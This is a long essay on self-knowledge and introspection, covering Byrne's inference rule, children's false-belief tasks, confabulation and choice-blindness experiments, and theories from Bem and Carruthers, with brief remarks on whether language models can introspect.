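An ordinary rule of inference can lead to a false belief even when its premise is true. If the streets are wet, it is reasonable to believe that it has rained, but a street-cleaning lorry may have passed. Byrne's rule, by contrast, is self-verifying, because nobody can reason from a premise without believing it. The premise need not be true or justified. A man who mistakenly believes, for no good reason, that his meeting is on Tuesday will still be right when he concludes that he believes it is. Byrne adds that the resulting beliefs are "safe", meaning that they could not easily have been false.

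George can rationally prefer Byrne's rule to the evidence of his umbrella, because his behaviour is fallible evidence of what he believes and he is clever enough to see that the rule cannot mislead him. The rule also bears on Kind's objection, because it gives George a way of learning his own beliefs that others cannot use. Anyone could infer George's beliefs from his umbrella just as he could, but his neighbour cannot learn what George believes by looking at the rain, even though the rain is also public evidence. In the sense of introspection used here, George is therefore not self-blind.

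So Shoemaker was right that a person with George's abilities would not be self-blind, but the constitutive account need not be the reason. On Byrne's account, "it is raining" and "I believe that it is raining" are separate beliefs, and a person infers the second from the first. *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge* (Parrott, 2017) argues on different grounds that even if self-blindness is impossible, the best explanation treats a person's mental states as wholly distinct from her beliefs about them.

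Several philosophers doubt that the step from "it is raining" to "I believe it is raining" is a proper inference. Markos Valaris points out that one can normally reason from a supposition. Someone who supposes that it is raining can infer that the streets will be wet, but not that she believes it is raining. Matthew Boyle objects that the step cannot look reasonable to the person who takes it, since the fact that it is raining does not generally imply that she believes it is. George could defend the step by explaining why the rule is self-verifying, but most people have never thought about that and answer just as confidently. Jordi Fernández avoids the problem by dropping the inference. On his view, seeing snow fall is a basis both for believing that it is snowing and for believing that one believes it. Richard Moran instead holds that a person may use the procedure because she is responsible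 for her own beliefs, which she is supposed to form by weighing reasons.

The procedure fails for past beliefs, because a woman who considers today whether there will be a war learns nothing about what she thought last year. Nishi Shah and David Velleman observed that it can also fail for present beliefs. If she had no opinion when she was asked, thinking about armies and treaties may give her one, and she will report a belief she has only just formed. She can't avoid this by resolving to draw no new conclusions, because she would have to know which conclusions she had already drawn.

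The procedure also works only for things a person firmly believes. Someone who is 70% confident of rain cannot start from "it will rain", because she doesn't fully believe it. If she has no view at all, she has no premise to start from, and to discover that she has no view, she must notice something about herself, that considering the question produced no answer. Desires are even harder to know this way. In an example from Krista Lawlor, a woman named Katherine stands by her son's crib and finds the words "have another" running through her head. She can't learn from facts about babies whether this is a real wish for another child or a passing daydream. Lawlor thinks Katherine has to interpret it, perhaps by imagining a newborn in her arms and noticing how she feels.

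Looking at the world produces an answer about a person's reasons for a belief, but it doesn't establish that the answer is right. If a woman is asked why she thinks it is raining, she will mention the forecast and the wet cat. These are good support for her belief, but they may not be what convinced her. She can't learn anything this way about the mechanism that produced the belief, because attending to the weather gives her no information about her neurons.

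Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* draws on Shoemaker to argue that current language models do not introspect. It challenges Comșa and Shanahan's definition, which counts a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. Zakharova objects that if monitoring one's own states were enough, many systems that plainly do not introspect would qualify. She also argues that a model has no lasting subject to do the introspecting, because only a written record connects one step of a conversation to the next. Even if a momentary subject were enough, she adds, introspection rules out mistakes about whose state is being reported. As Shoemaker noted, a hungry person has no room for the thought "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" A model that estimates its temperature setting from the style of its text can make this mistake, since another program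 could have written the text. This argument is convincing for temperature, but it would not rule out every self-report based on public information. A woman who goes from "it is raining" to "I believe that it is raining" starts from a public fact, yet she cannot have picked out someone else's belief by mistake. The objection therefore depends on whether the same step would work equally well for describing somebody else.

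### The concept of belief

Shoemaker's argument does not explain how George got the concept of belief. The University of Notre Dame guide questions why Shoemaker may limit his claim to creatures that have the relevant concepts, when an animal might have sensations without beliefs about them. It offers a comparison: necessarily, any human who is short-lived by our standards lives less than 120 years. This is true because of what "short-lived" means, and it reveals nothing about human nature. Similarly, George's self-knowledge might come from what it takes to have the concept of belief rather than from the nature of belief. Perhaps nobody counts as understanding belief unless she can apply the concept to herself. Creatures without the concept would then have beliefs but no knowledge of them, and a person would have to acquire the concept, as children seem to do over several years, before she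 could know her own beliefs without observation.

Following Byrne's rule requires little grasp of the concept of belief. A child who had only learned to put "I believe that" in front of whatever she was about to say would follow the rule perfectly and always be right about her present beliefs, even if she had no idea that a belief can be false. Nobody would notice this gap until they asked her what someone else believes or what she used to believe.

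## Children who misreport what they believed a minute ago

A psychologist shows a three-year-old girl a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and asks what is in it. "Smarties," she says. The psychologist opens the tube to show her that it contains pencils, closes it and asks what she thought was inside when she first saw it. About 70% of three-year-olds say "pencils". They tend to give the same answer when the psychologist asks what another child, who has not looked inside, will think is in the tube.

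Developmental psychologists call this the unexpected contents task. They use it mainly to find out when children understand that a person can have a false belief, but the question about the child's own belief also tests self-knowledge. The girl gets this question wrong even though she said the right answer aloud a minute earlier. Her older brother could have corrected her if he had been listening, so on this question an outsider with the same public evidence can know her mind better than she does.

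Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987), in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, argued that three-year-olds lack a concept they need. They tested this against simpler explanations, such as children forgetting the key facts or misunderstanding the question. In 1988 Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington asked children about both their own earlier belief and someone else's, and found that those who answered one question correctly were more likely to get the other right.

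Later researchers disagree about which question was easier. Sobel (2023) writes in *Growing out of your own mind* that children did better on the question about themselves in the 1987 study and on the question about someone else in the 1988 study. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, cite the 1988 study as finding no difference. They also point out that such studies had only 16 to 20 participants and could easily have missed a small difference.

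### Results from thousands of children

Wellman and colleagues combined the results of 178 studies of false belief. At two and a half, children were wrong about another person's belief more than 80% of the time. This is much worse than chance, since nearly all the tasks had two plausible answers and guessing would give the right one half the time. Children were right about half the time at three years eight months, and about three quarters of the time a year later. Wellman and colleagues also compared 117 groups of children asked about their own earlier belief with 118 groups asked a closely matched question about someone else's. They found no significant difference, and at the younger ages the scores were almost identical.

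Sobel repeated the comparison with newer studies and added 1,231 children from his own laboratory, most of whom had seen a crayon box with birthday candles inside. Young three-year-olds did slightly better on the question about themselves, while older four-year-olds did slightly better on the question about someone else. Sobel's simulations suggest that even an experiment with 200 three-year-olds and 200 four-year-olds would detect an effect this small less than half the time.

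In the same data from Sobel's laboratory, 36% of the children who were right about the other person were wrong about themselves, and 34% of those who were wrong about the other person were right about themselves. So the two answers matched, both right or both wrong, for about 65% of the children. When children in the studies that Wellman and colleagues collected did two similar false-belief tasks in a row, their answers matched 84% of the time. The procedures differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the questions about self and other do not draw on exactly the same ability.

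### One theory for oneself and others

Gopnik thought these errors undermined the idea that people know their own minds directly. She argued in *How we know our minds* (1993) that at about age four, children start to understand the mind as something that represents the world and can therefore misrepresent it. They apply this understanding to their own minds and to other people's. Younger children do not have it yet, so they cannot understand that they thought the tube held sweets when it held pencils. Psychologists call this view the theory theory, because it compares a child's understanding of minds to a scientific theory.

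Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff later claimed more widely that children begin to report each kind of mental state correctly at about the same age in themselves as in other people. Before they are three, children can report what they and others are pretending, imagining or looking at. They begin to report desires correctly between three and four, and false beliefs after four. The theory theory predicts this pattern, whereas someone who thinks we observe our own minds directly has to explain why children can't report their own false beliefs until they understand other people's.

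Adults do not feel as if they infer what they think. Gopnik proposed that this is because practice can make an inference feel like perception. An experienced birdwatcher, for example, simply sees a hawk, although she once had to learn about wing shapes and tails. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, defends a related view of adults.

The theory theory still needs an account of what evidence people use when they apply the theory to themselves. Behaviour is not enough, since a person in a dark room can know that he is thinking about dinner. Gopnik suggested that people may also detect their own mental activity in a vague way, and called this "the Cartesian buzz". Nichols and Stich reply that they have no idea how someone could learn from a buzz that he wants to spend next Christmas in Paris. If the evidence is instead the desire itself, they argue, he can simply report it and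 does not need the theory. This objection is good, but it is about adults and does not explain why three-year-olds say "pencils".

### Answering with the facts

One possible explanation is that young children answer questions about belief by stating the facts. Wellman and colleagues describe an experiment in which a child knows that a cup behind a screen is blue. A woman named Ellie, who cannot see the cup, says she thinks it is white. The experimenter asks the child what color the child thinks the cup is, and then what color Ellie thinks it is. Three-year-olds consistently said that Ellie thought the cup was blue, although they only had to repeat what she had just told them.

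A child who always answers with the facts in effect applies Byrne's rule to people and times for which it does not work. She will be wrong about Ellie's belief and about what she herself used to think was in the tube, but right about her present beliefs. She can report her present beliefs correctly without a theory of mind or an inner monitor, so a correct report is very weak evidence about how a child knows her own mind.

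Children's tendency to answer with the facts cannot fully explain their errors, though. In some versions of these tasks, the experimenter removes the object, so the child has no current fact to report in place of the belief. This helps, but the youngest children still do only about as well as if they were guessing. Wellman and colleagues found that no change to the task, or combination of changes, reliably raised them above that level. So young children seem to lack some understanding of belief, rather than just failing to show it.

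### A question about the past

The girl with the tube has to report what she believed a minute ago, not what she believes now. The psychologist Paul Harris argued that she therefore has difficulty with memory, because she has to set aside what she now knows to recall what she used to think. Her mistake also does not count against Shoemaker's constitutive account, because that account concerns the present beliefs of people who already have the concept of belief.

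Three-year-olds can remember some of their past mental states. Gopnik and Virginia Slaughter asked children to pretend that an empty glass held orange juice, and then that it held hot chocolate. Nearly all of them could say what they had pretended first. Three-year-olds did much worse with hunger. After those who had said they were hungry ate as much as they wanted, between 30% and 40% of them denied that they had been hungry before the snack.

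Harris's explanation fits the hunger result well, since a child who is now full has to set aside how she feels. It also fits the pretence result, because pretending that the glass holds hot chocolate does not show that it was wrong to pretend it held orange juice. The children might also have done well at pretence by remembering what the experimenter had told them to pretend, although the girl with the tube could likewise have remembered saying "Smarties" and still misreported what she had believed.

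Nichols and Stich use the memory explanation to defend their Monitoring Mechanism, the inner device that copies a belief and adds "I believe that" to the front. When the girl first sees the tube, they suggest, the mechanism correctly records that she believes it contains sweets, and this record becomes a memory. Later, she uses her immature theory of mind to infer that she must have believed it contained pencils. She now has two conflicting beliefs about her past, and she usually relies on the inferred one because the memory is weaker.

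Nichols and Stich admit that this would look like a convenient assumption without independent evidence. They find some in an experiment by Tim German and Alan Leslie, in which a child hid a biscuit, went behind a screen while someone moved it, and then looked for it in the wrong place. Some children then watched a video of themselves doing this, and others watched another child in the same situation. Those who saw themselves were much more likely to say that the child in the video had a false belief. Nichols and Stich argue that watching themselves should help children more than watching another child only if they have memories of their own beliefs that the video can strengthen.

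The experiment supports the memory explanation more strongly than it supports the monitor. A child who watches herself can also remember carrying the biscuit across the room and putting it down, but she has no such memories of the other child. Her memories of what she did might be enough for her to work out what she believed.

Some further evidence suggests that memory matters. Adults and children often think they knew something all along when they have only just learned it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Sobel cites a study in which children with more hindsight bias did worse on a set of false-belief tasks that included questions about their own beliefs. The researchers found no significant link in a set that asked only about other people. Sobel suggests that four-year-olds may understand that their belief was false but have trouble remembering it, which would explain why they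 do slightly better with other people's beliefs.

Memory does not explain why children also fail the question about someone else's belief. Nichols and Stich accept Gopnik's account of that failure, so they need two explanations for what look like two versions of one mistake. Their account is also harder to test than hers, because they predict that children will detect their own mental states early, but not whether this will happen before children can detect other people's or at the same time.

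### Knowing that one doesn't know

Questions about the present are a better test of Gopnik's view. In 1988 Heinz Wimmer and colleagues let some children look inside a box and kept others from looking. They asked each child, "Do you know what is in the box or do you not know that?" Three-year-olds did well. The three-year-olds then watched another child either look or not look, and Nichols and Stich report that they did significantly worse on almost the same question about that child.

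This counts against the idea that self-knowledge and knowledge of others depend entirely on the same theory. If a three-year-old worked out whether she knew what was in the box by applying a rule such as "people who have looked know," she could apply it equally well to the other child, since she saw whether he had looked. She evidently had some other way to answer for herself. The simplest possibility is that she tried to say what was in the box and noticed whether an answer came to mind. Others cannot use this method to find out what she knows, so it counts as introspection in the sense used here, although it does not require a dedicated monitor. A defender of Gopnik could still say that the child was applying a theory to some inner evidence, but the theory would then explain very little.

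The way young children talk supports the same conclusion. Sobel cites a study by Harris and colleagues in which two- and three-year-olds were more likely to say "I don't know" than "You don't know", and more likely to ask whether someone else knew something than whether they themselves did. This is weaker evidence, because adults constantly ask small children questions, which gives them many more occasions to say "I don't know". A two-year-old may also say it just to avoid answering.

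Nichols and Stich also cite an experiment on pretence by Rosen and colleagues, in which three-year-olds watched a television programme whose characters sat on a bench and pretended to be on an aeroplane. When the researchers asked what the characters were thinking about, 90% of the children said sitting on a bench. Children did much better at remembering their own pretend orange juice, but they could answer that question by repeating an instruction, whereas the television task required them to interpret strangers on a screen.

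### What children have to learn

Even if a three-year-old can tell directly whether she knows what is in a box, she still has to learn that beliefs can be false. Conversation seems to help. According to Wellman and colleagues, two-year-olds whose families often talked about emotions and their causes understood false belief better at four. These families may differ in other ways too, so the finding doesn't prove that talking made the difference. Deaf preschoolers with hearing parents do poorly on false-belief tests, and these children probably have few conversations about what people think and feel. If conversation does help, children would be learning partly from other people how to describe their own past mistakes.

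Children also have to learn to say how they came to know something. In experiments by Gopnik, Daniela O'Neill and colleagues, children found out what was in a drawer by looking, being told or working it out from a clue. The experimenters then asked how they knew. Four-year-olds usually answered correctly, but three-year-olds often said they had seen an object when someone had only told them about it. They made similar mistakes about how another person knew. This is a question about process, in the sense used earlier, and Gopnik's opponents Nichols and Stich agree with her on it. They hold that the monitor they propose can only detect the knowledge, and that the child needs a theory of mind to work out where it came from.

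## People who explain choices wrongly

Three-year-olds often cannot say how they found out what is in a drawer, but adults usually can. Adults can also usually give a reason for choosing one thing over another, but a long series of experiments suggests that these reasons are often wrong. Some psychologists and philosophers take this as support for the inferential account. Most of the experiments support a narrower conclusion, because they test whether people know what caused a choice, not whether they know what they think now.

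### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment presented as a consumer survey. Fifty-two passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that it mattered because shoppers tend to hold off choosing until they have seen everything.

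On their account, the shoppers explained their choice by judging what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by observing the process that had produced it. Sheerness is a sensible reason to prefer a pair of stockings, while the pair's position on a table is not. Similarly, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may just be applying a general theory of why people enjoy parties, after quickly checking that the people he most dislikes were not there. Such explanations are right whenever the plausible cause is the real one, as when a man says he dislikes a stranger because the stranger hit him. The same account might explain why a language model describes the schoolbook method of addition when it has added the numbers some other way.

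Even a correct explanation may therefore be a guess. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. Most did not think of turning one cord into a pendulum until Maier casually set it swinging. They then typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited it and denied that the swinging cord had helped. This made Nisbett and Wilson doubt that even the people who named the right hint had noticed its effect.

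People also report influences that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a film while a power saw ran in the corridor, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who watched without the noise.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the subjects' reports. Position may also have affected the choice through something the shopper did notice. If the last pair she handled felt softest because it was the last, she was right that she chose it for its softness but didn't know why it felt that way.

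*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related criticism. It argues that sceptics have tested whether people know the psychological causes of a decision, when the proper object of introspection is the decision process itself. It also argues that they have confused introspection with reasoning about a decision or recalling it afterwards. If so, a shopper's account of what went through her mind may still be accurate, but it does not answer the interviewer's question about why she chose that pair. The answer has to include the pair's position, which no shopper mentioned.

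In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed a more general rule, that people can report accurately on whatever they are attending to, especially if they think aloud as they work. Someone who multiplies 24 by 6 in her head can say that six fours are twenty-four and that she is carrying the two. Her reports will be less reliable after a delay, and even less reliable if she is asked about something she never attended to, because she then has to infer an answer. By this rule, a shopper who never thought about position could not report its influence.

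Nisbett and Wilson would count the steps of the multiplication as content and deny that they reveal the process. But those steps are much of what people mean by how a person got her answer, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson also allowed that people might do better if an experimenter interrupted them at the right moment or coached them in what to look for.

### Explanations from people who never saw the file

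If people explain their judgments with theories that everyone shares, an outsider should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. They varied whether readers learned that she was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether readers expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant in four ways and said how each factor had influenced each rating. The researchers could work out each factor's actual effect by comparing the ratings of readers who were exposed to it with the ratings of those who were not.

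The outsiders never saw the file. They answered general questions, such as how learning that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Rating of the applicant | Readers' explanations and outsiders' | Readers' explanations and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic | 0.84 | 0.14 |
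| How intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were right about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson thought this was because the culture has quite clear rules about what should count as a sign of intelligence. For the other ratings, the readers' explanations had almost no relation to the actual influences, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than that of an outsider given only a general description of the situation. The readers failed this test even though they had much more information than the outsiders.

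The low correlations are less secure than they look, however. Each is based on averages for only five facts, and the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.14 over five points runs from about −0.85 to 0.9. Averages also hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee makes half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and every reader reports this correctly. The average effect and the average report are then both zero. An outsider who guesses that spilled coffee makes no difference will match the average perfectly without knowing how it affected any particular reader.

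Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller criticised the study's statistics in 1978. They reanalysed its data and found evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes. Researchers who compare each person's report with that person's own choices have since found considerable accuracy in the reports.

### Switched photographs

The stockings experiment has a similar limitation, since it shows that position influenced the group but not that any particular shopper was wrong. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a method that could show when an individual's explanation was wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the participant had rejected. The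 participant then explained why she had chosen it.

Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at the time, and no more than 26% when everything they reported afterwards is included. They did somewhat better when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Independent raters found the explanations of switched choices as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real ones. Some explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had. For instance, a man who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations fitted the original choice. One participant praised a smile while holding the picture of a solemn woman.

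Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many researchers had cited but none had developed into a research programme.

A participant who explains a switched choice is wrong about something she did a few seconds earlier. She may well like the face she is now holding and know what she likes about it, so "I like her smile" can be true even though "I chose her for her smile" is false. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people can even come to like a rejected option more after an experimenter passes it off as their choice.

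In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people made the opposite mistake and very confidently rejected a face they had wanted when they had reached it by the wrong movement. They evidently kept better track of the movement they had intended than of the face they had wanted, so they were not blind to their intentions in general.

Johansson and colleagues also described the card trick, as a hypothetical experiment, to participants who had not mentioned any switches. Of those who had missed every switch, 84% believed they would have noticed the switches in such an experiment. People are similarly confident in their explanations of themselves. The psychologist Emily Pronin calls this the introspection illusion. People treat their own introspection as direct insight into the sources of their thoughts and feelings, but regard other people's as unreliable. Nisbett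 and Wilson thought this confidence persists partly because people lack feedback. A man who blames his insomnia on stress can always find some stress in his life, and if he sleeps well after a terrible day, he can say the stress wore him out.

### Whether people notice and say nothing

Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the wrong photograph but kept quiet out of politeness or uncertainty. When the interviewers asked whether anything had seemed odd, participants reported only one switch that they had not already pointed out. They reported the other late detections only after more specific questions.

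Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, reached a different conclusion. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which switched 8 of their 30 choices. Participants looked at each switched picture for five seconds before explaining their choice, and they reported 56% of the switches at the time. When the experimenters then revealed the manipulation and showed them a sheet of all the pairs, they picked out 84% of the switched ones, with few false alarms. They caught 92% of the switches at one stage or the other. Their pupils also widened more for switched pictures than for the ones they had chosen, even when they did not mention the switch.

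Ten participants never mentioned a switch while explaining their choices. Nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen anyway. If that is true, they were not confabulating in the sense used here, because a confabulated account is sincere.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. A participant could identify a switched pair on the sheet by remembering which picture she had explained and seeing that she preferred the other, even if she had noticed nothing at the time. Her pupils may have widened because her brain registered a mismatch she was unaware of. The participants' unprompted remarks are more convincing. Before the experimenters revealed anything, 30 of the 41 said some pictures were not the ones they had chosen, including at least three of the ten who had kept quiet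 until then.

The result still does not show that Johansson's participants noticed the card trick. Grassi's participants saw more switches and could blame a wrong key or a faulty program. A person who watches a photograph slide across the table towards her has little reason to doubt that it is the one she chose. Grassi and colleagues found unreported detections again in a second experiment, in which 23 people chose between faces, but they ran that experiment on a computer too.

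Other studies have also found that people report far fewer switches at the time than they identify later. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants noticed 19% of switches at the time and 61% at some point. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports about 10% at the time and over 50% afterwards for adolescents. Participants in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* detected 40.5% of 264 manipulations. The famous 13% is therefore a low figure from one design and a poor measure of how little people know about their choices.

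Claire Petitmengin and colleagues argued in 2013 that people can also learn to do better. They used a version of the switched photographs, but an interviewer helped some participants recall the moment of choice and describe it in detail. These participants detected far more of the switches. Guided questioning may uncover information that people have but do not normally attend to, as Ericsson and Simon's rule would suggest. It may also help by giving people more time with their memory of the face, or by making them suspicious. Either way, failing to notice a switch does not prove that a person could not access the information.

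### Explaining what the other hemisphere did

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech. The left hemisphere receives visual information from the right of the point a person is looking at, and the right hemisphere receives it from the left. An experimenter can therefore show a picture to only one hemisphere of such a "split-brain" patient.

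In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left hemisphere of a patient known as P.S., and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. They then asked him to point to related pictures that both hemispheres could see. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The shovel presumably went with the snow, which his speaking hemisphere had not seen. Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of whatever the person does. NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors, used this idea to introduce the experiment with switched faces.

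The patient's explanation was false. He lacked the true one because surgery had cut the usual connection between the part of his brain that saw the snow and the part that spoke. His case shows that a person can invent a reason without feeling that they are guessing. It does not show that people with intact brains lack access to their reasons, because they still have the connection he lost.

More recent work has also cast doubt on how completely the surgery divides a person. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues described two patients who could indicate, aloud or with either hand, that something had appeared on either side of their view and where it was, although they could not compare a picture on one side with a picture on the other. If the speaking hemisphere receives some information about both sides, the standard explanation of P.S.'s answer is less secure. But the older result may well stand,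 because knowing that something appeared on the left is much less than knowing that it was snow and that it led to the choice of a shovel.

### Learning one's attitudes from one's behaviour

Daryl Bem had already proposed a general theory of this kind in the 1960s. According to his self-perception theory, people learn their attitudes and feelings partly by observing what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. They rely on this most when inner cues are weak or ambiguous, because they are then in much the same position as an outside observer.

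Bem used the theory to explain a well-known result. When students write an essay against their own opinion, and believe they chose freely to do so, their opinion usually moves towards the essay. Students who write under pressure or for a large payment do not change their minds. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance holds that the students who believe they chose freely feel uncomfortable about contradicting themselves and change their opinion to relieve the discomfort. Bem thought they inferred their opinion from what they had freely written, as a reader of the essay might.

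Bem and Keith McConnell asked students who had written such essays what they had thought a week earlier. Those whose opinions had moved said they had thought the same all along, like the girl who says she always thought there were pencils in the tube. The students evidently did not notice that they had changed their minds, which fits Bem's theory, since it does not require them to feel any conflict. But the discomfort might have faded by the time they answered. Their mistake was also about a past opinion, so it does not show how they knew their present one.

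An experiment by Stuart Valins and Alice Ray poses a problem for Bem's self-perception theory. People who were afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. It sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock, but not when they saw snakes. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were not heartbeats. On Bem's account, they had inferred from their calm heartbeat that they were not so frightened of snakes. Yet when the researchers asked how frightened they were, their answers showed no sign of this. In most of the similar studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, people's behaviour or bodily reactions also changed, but what they said about themselves did not. The theory is supposed to explain what people say about themselves, so an inference that affects only their behaviour gives it little support.

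Evidence also suggests that inner cues can be useful. Wilson and colleagues asked people to rate some puzzles and then recorded how long they played with each. The ratings predicted playing time less well for people who had first written down their reasons for liking or disliking the puzzles. Other studies have found that people's reported attitudes match their behaviour better when they are asked to concentrate on their feelings. This would be surprising if people could learn their attitudes only from their behaviour. The puzzle study also suggests that looking for the causes of an attitude can make people worse at reporting the attitude itself, since they may adjust a sound report of what they like to fit a poor theory of why they like it.

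### Carruthers's single faculty

Bem's theory leaves open what happens when inner cues are strong. Peter Carruthers applies the inferential account to nearly all thoughts and counts more kinds of evidence. He proposes a single mind-reading faculty that works on information the brain makes available to many of its systems at once, such as sights, sounds and bodily feelings. Mental images and inner speech are available in the same way, because the brain produces them with the same sensory systems. Judgments and decisions are not available in this way, so a person has to interpret sensory evidence to know that she has judged or decided something.

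This gives Carruthers an answer to the case of the person lying in a dark room. She pictures a bowl of pasta and hears herself say inwardly, "I'll cook tonight." She can know about the image and the words without interpreting any behaviour. But the words are not a decision, since she could say them while rehearsing a conversation or making a joke. According to Carruthers, her mind-reading faculty interprets them as a sign that she has decided to cook, and does so so quickly that she seems to know her decision directly.

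Carruthers's theory predicts that people will make mistakes about their present attitudes when the sensory evidence is misleading, and that these mistakes will feel no different from real self-knowledge. It also predicts that damage to the ability to understand other minds will damage self-knowledge, and vice versa. This second prediction is hard to test because people usually have better evidence about themselves than about others. For example, some three-year-olds can tell whether they themselves know what is in a box but are worse at telling whether another child knows, which may seem to contradict the theory. Carruthers could reply that a child notices whether a picture or word comes to her own mind but has no such evidence about anyone else.

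Carruthers uses confabulation as evidence that there is no inner sense for attitudes. Nichols, Stich and Goldman can reply that people have an inner route to their present attitudes and use theories only to explain what caused them. Carruthers answers that people would be using two methods without feeling a difference between them. But people are often unaware of how they know something, as when colour-blind people pick out red by other cues without realising it. The lack of a felt difference is therefore weak evidence for a single method.

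Carruthers needs cases in which people are wrong about what they think at the moment they speak, and these are much rarer than mistakes about causes. In one possible case, from Gazzaniga's work, an experimenter showed the word "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere, and the patient got up. When the experimenter asked where he was going, he said he was getting a Coke. He may have been wrong about his present intention, or he may have formed that intention as he answered. If he formed it then, his report was true of what he now meant to do and false only as an explanation of why he had stood up.

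Carruthers also cites experiments in which students nod or shake their heads while listening to a message, supposedly to test their headphones. Those who nod tend to agree more with what they hear. He thinks they interpret their nodding as a sign of agreement. But Pablo Briñol and Richard Petty found that when the arguments were weak, nodding made people agree less. Nodding seems to have made them more confident in whatever they were already thinking, including their objections. If so, it changed what they believed, and they may have reported the new belief correctly.

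The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has collected some of the most direct evidence about present thoughts. He gives people a device that beeps at random moments and asks them to note what was in their minds just before the beep. Some describe definite thoughts without words or images. A shopper might report that she was wondering whether to buy a box of cereal, though she hadn't put the question into words or pictured anything. On Carruthers's view, she should have had some sensory evidence for this, and he replies that she did, because she was standing in front of the cereal and looking at the box. An outsider who saw her there might have guessed the same thing. Comparing her accounts with an outsider's guesses could show whether they usually agree, but when they differ, there is no independent record of her thoughts to check them against.

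## Reporting how one weighed the options: one test for people and language models

A shopper's account of how she weighed her options is easier to check than her report of a passing thought, because a long series of her choices shows how much each feature influenced them. Psychologists have tested people this way, and researchers have since given language models almost the same test.

### Working out the weights from the choices

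Suppose a woman compares many pairs of homes that differ in price, size and light. A simple theory is that she gives each feature a weight, multiplies it by the home's score on that feature, adds up the results and tends to choose the home with the higher total. In the table, scores run from 0 for the lowest value on offer to 1 for the highest. Price has a negative weight because she would rather pay less.

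| Feature | Her weight | Home A's score | Home B's score | Weight × score, A | Weight × score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | −1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.90 | −0.40 |
| Size | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Light | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Total | | | | −0.32 | 0.08 |

A researcher who sees only her choices can estimate the weights by logistic regression. This method assumes that the probability of her choosing Home A is

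1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*)),

where *s* is A's total minus B's. Here *s* is −0.40, so she would choose A about 40% of the time. The regression searches for the weights that make her actual choices most probable. If she keeps giving up space to save money, for example, it will give price a larger weight than size. One choice reveals very little, but a hundred varied ones usually give a good estimate.

The researcher then asks her how much each feature mattered, on a scale from −100 to 100. Suppose the regression gives −100 for price, 60 for size and 20 for light, and she says −80, 20 and 60. The two sets of numbers correlate at 0.87, even though she swapped the weights for size and light. The correlation is high mostly because she knows that a high price counts against a home, which anyone could have guessed. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge unless researchers also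 measure how well an outsider can guess the weights, or give the subject preferences that nobody could guess.

### People choosing homes and films

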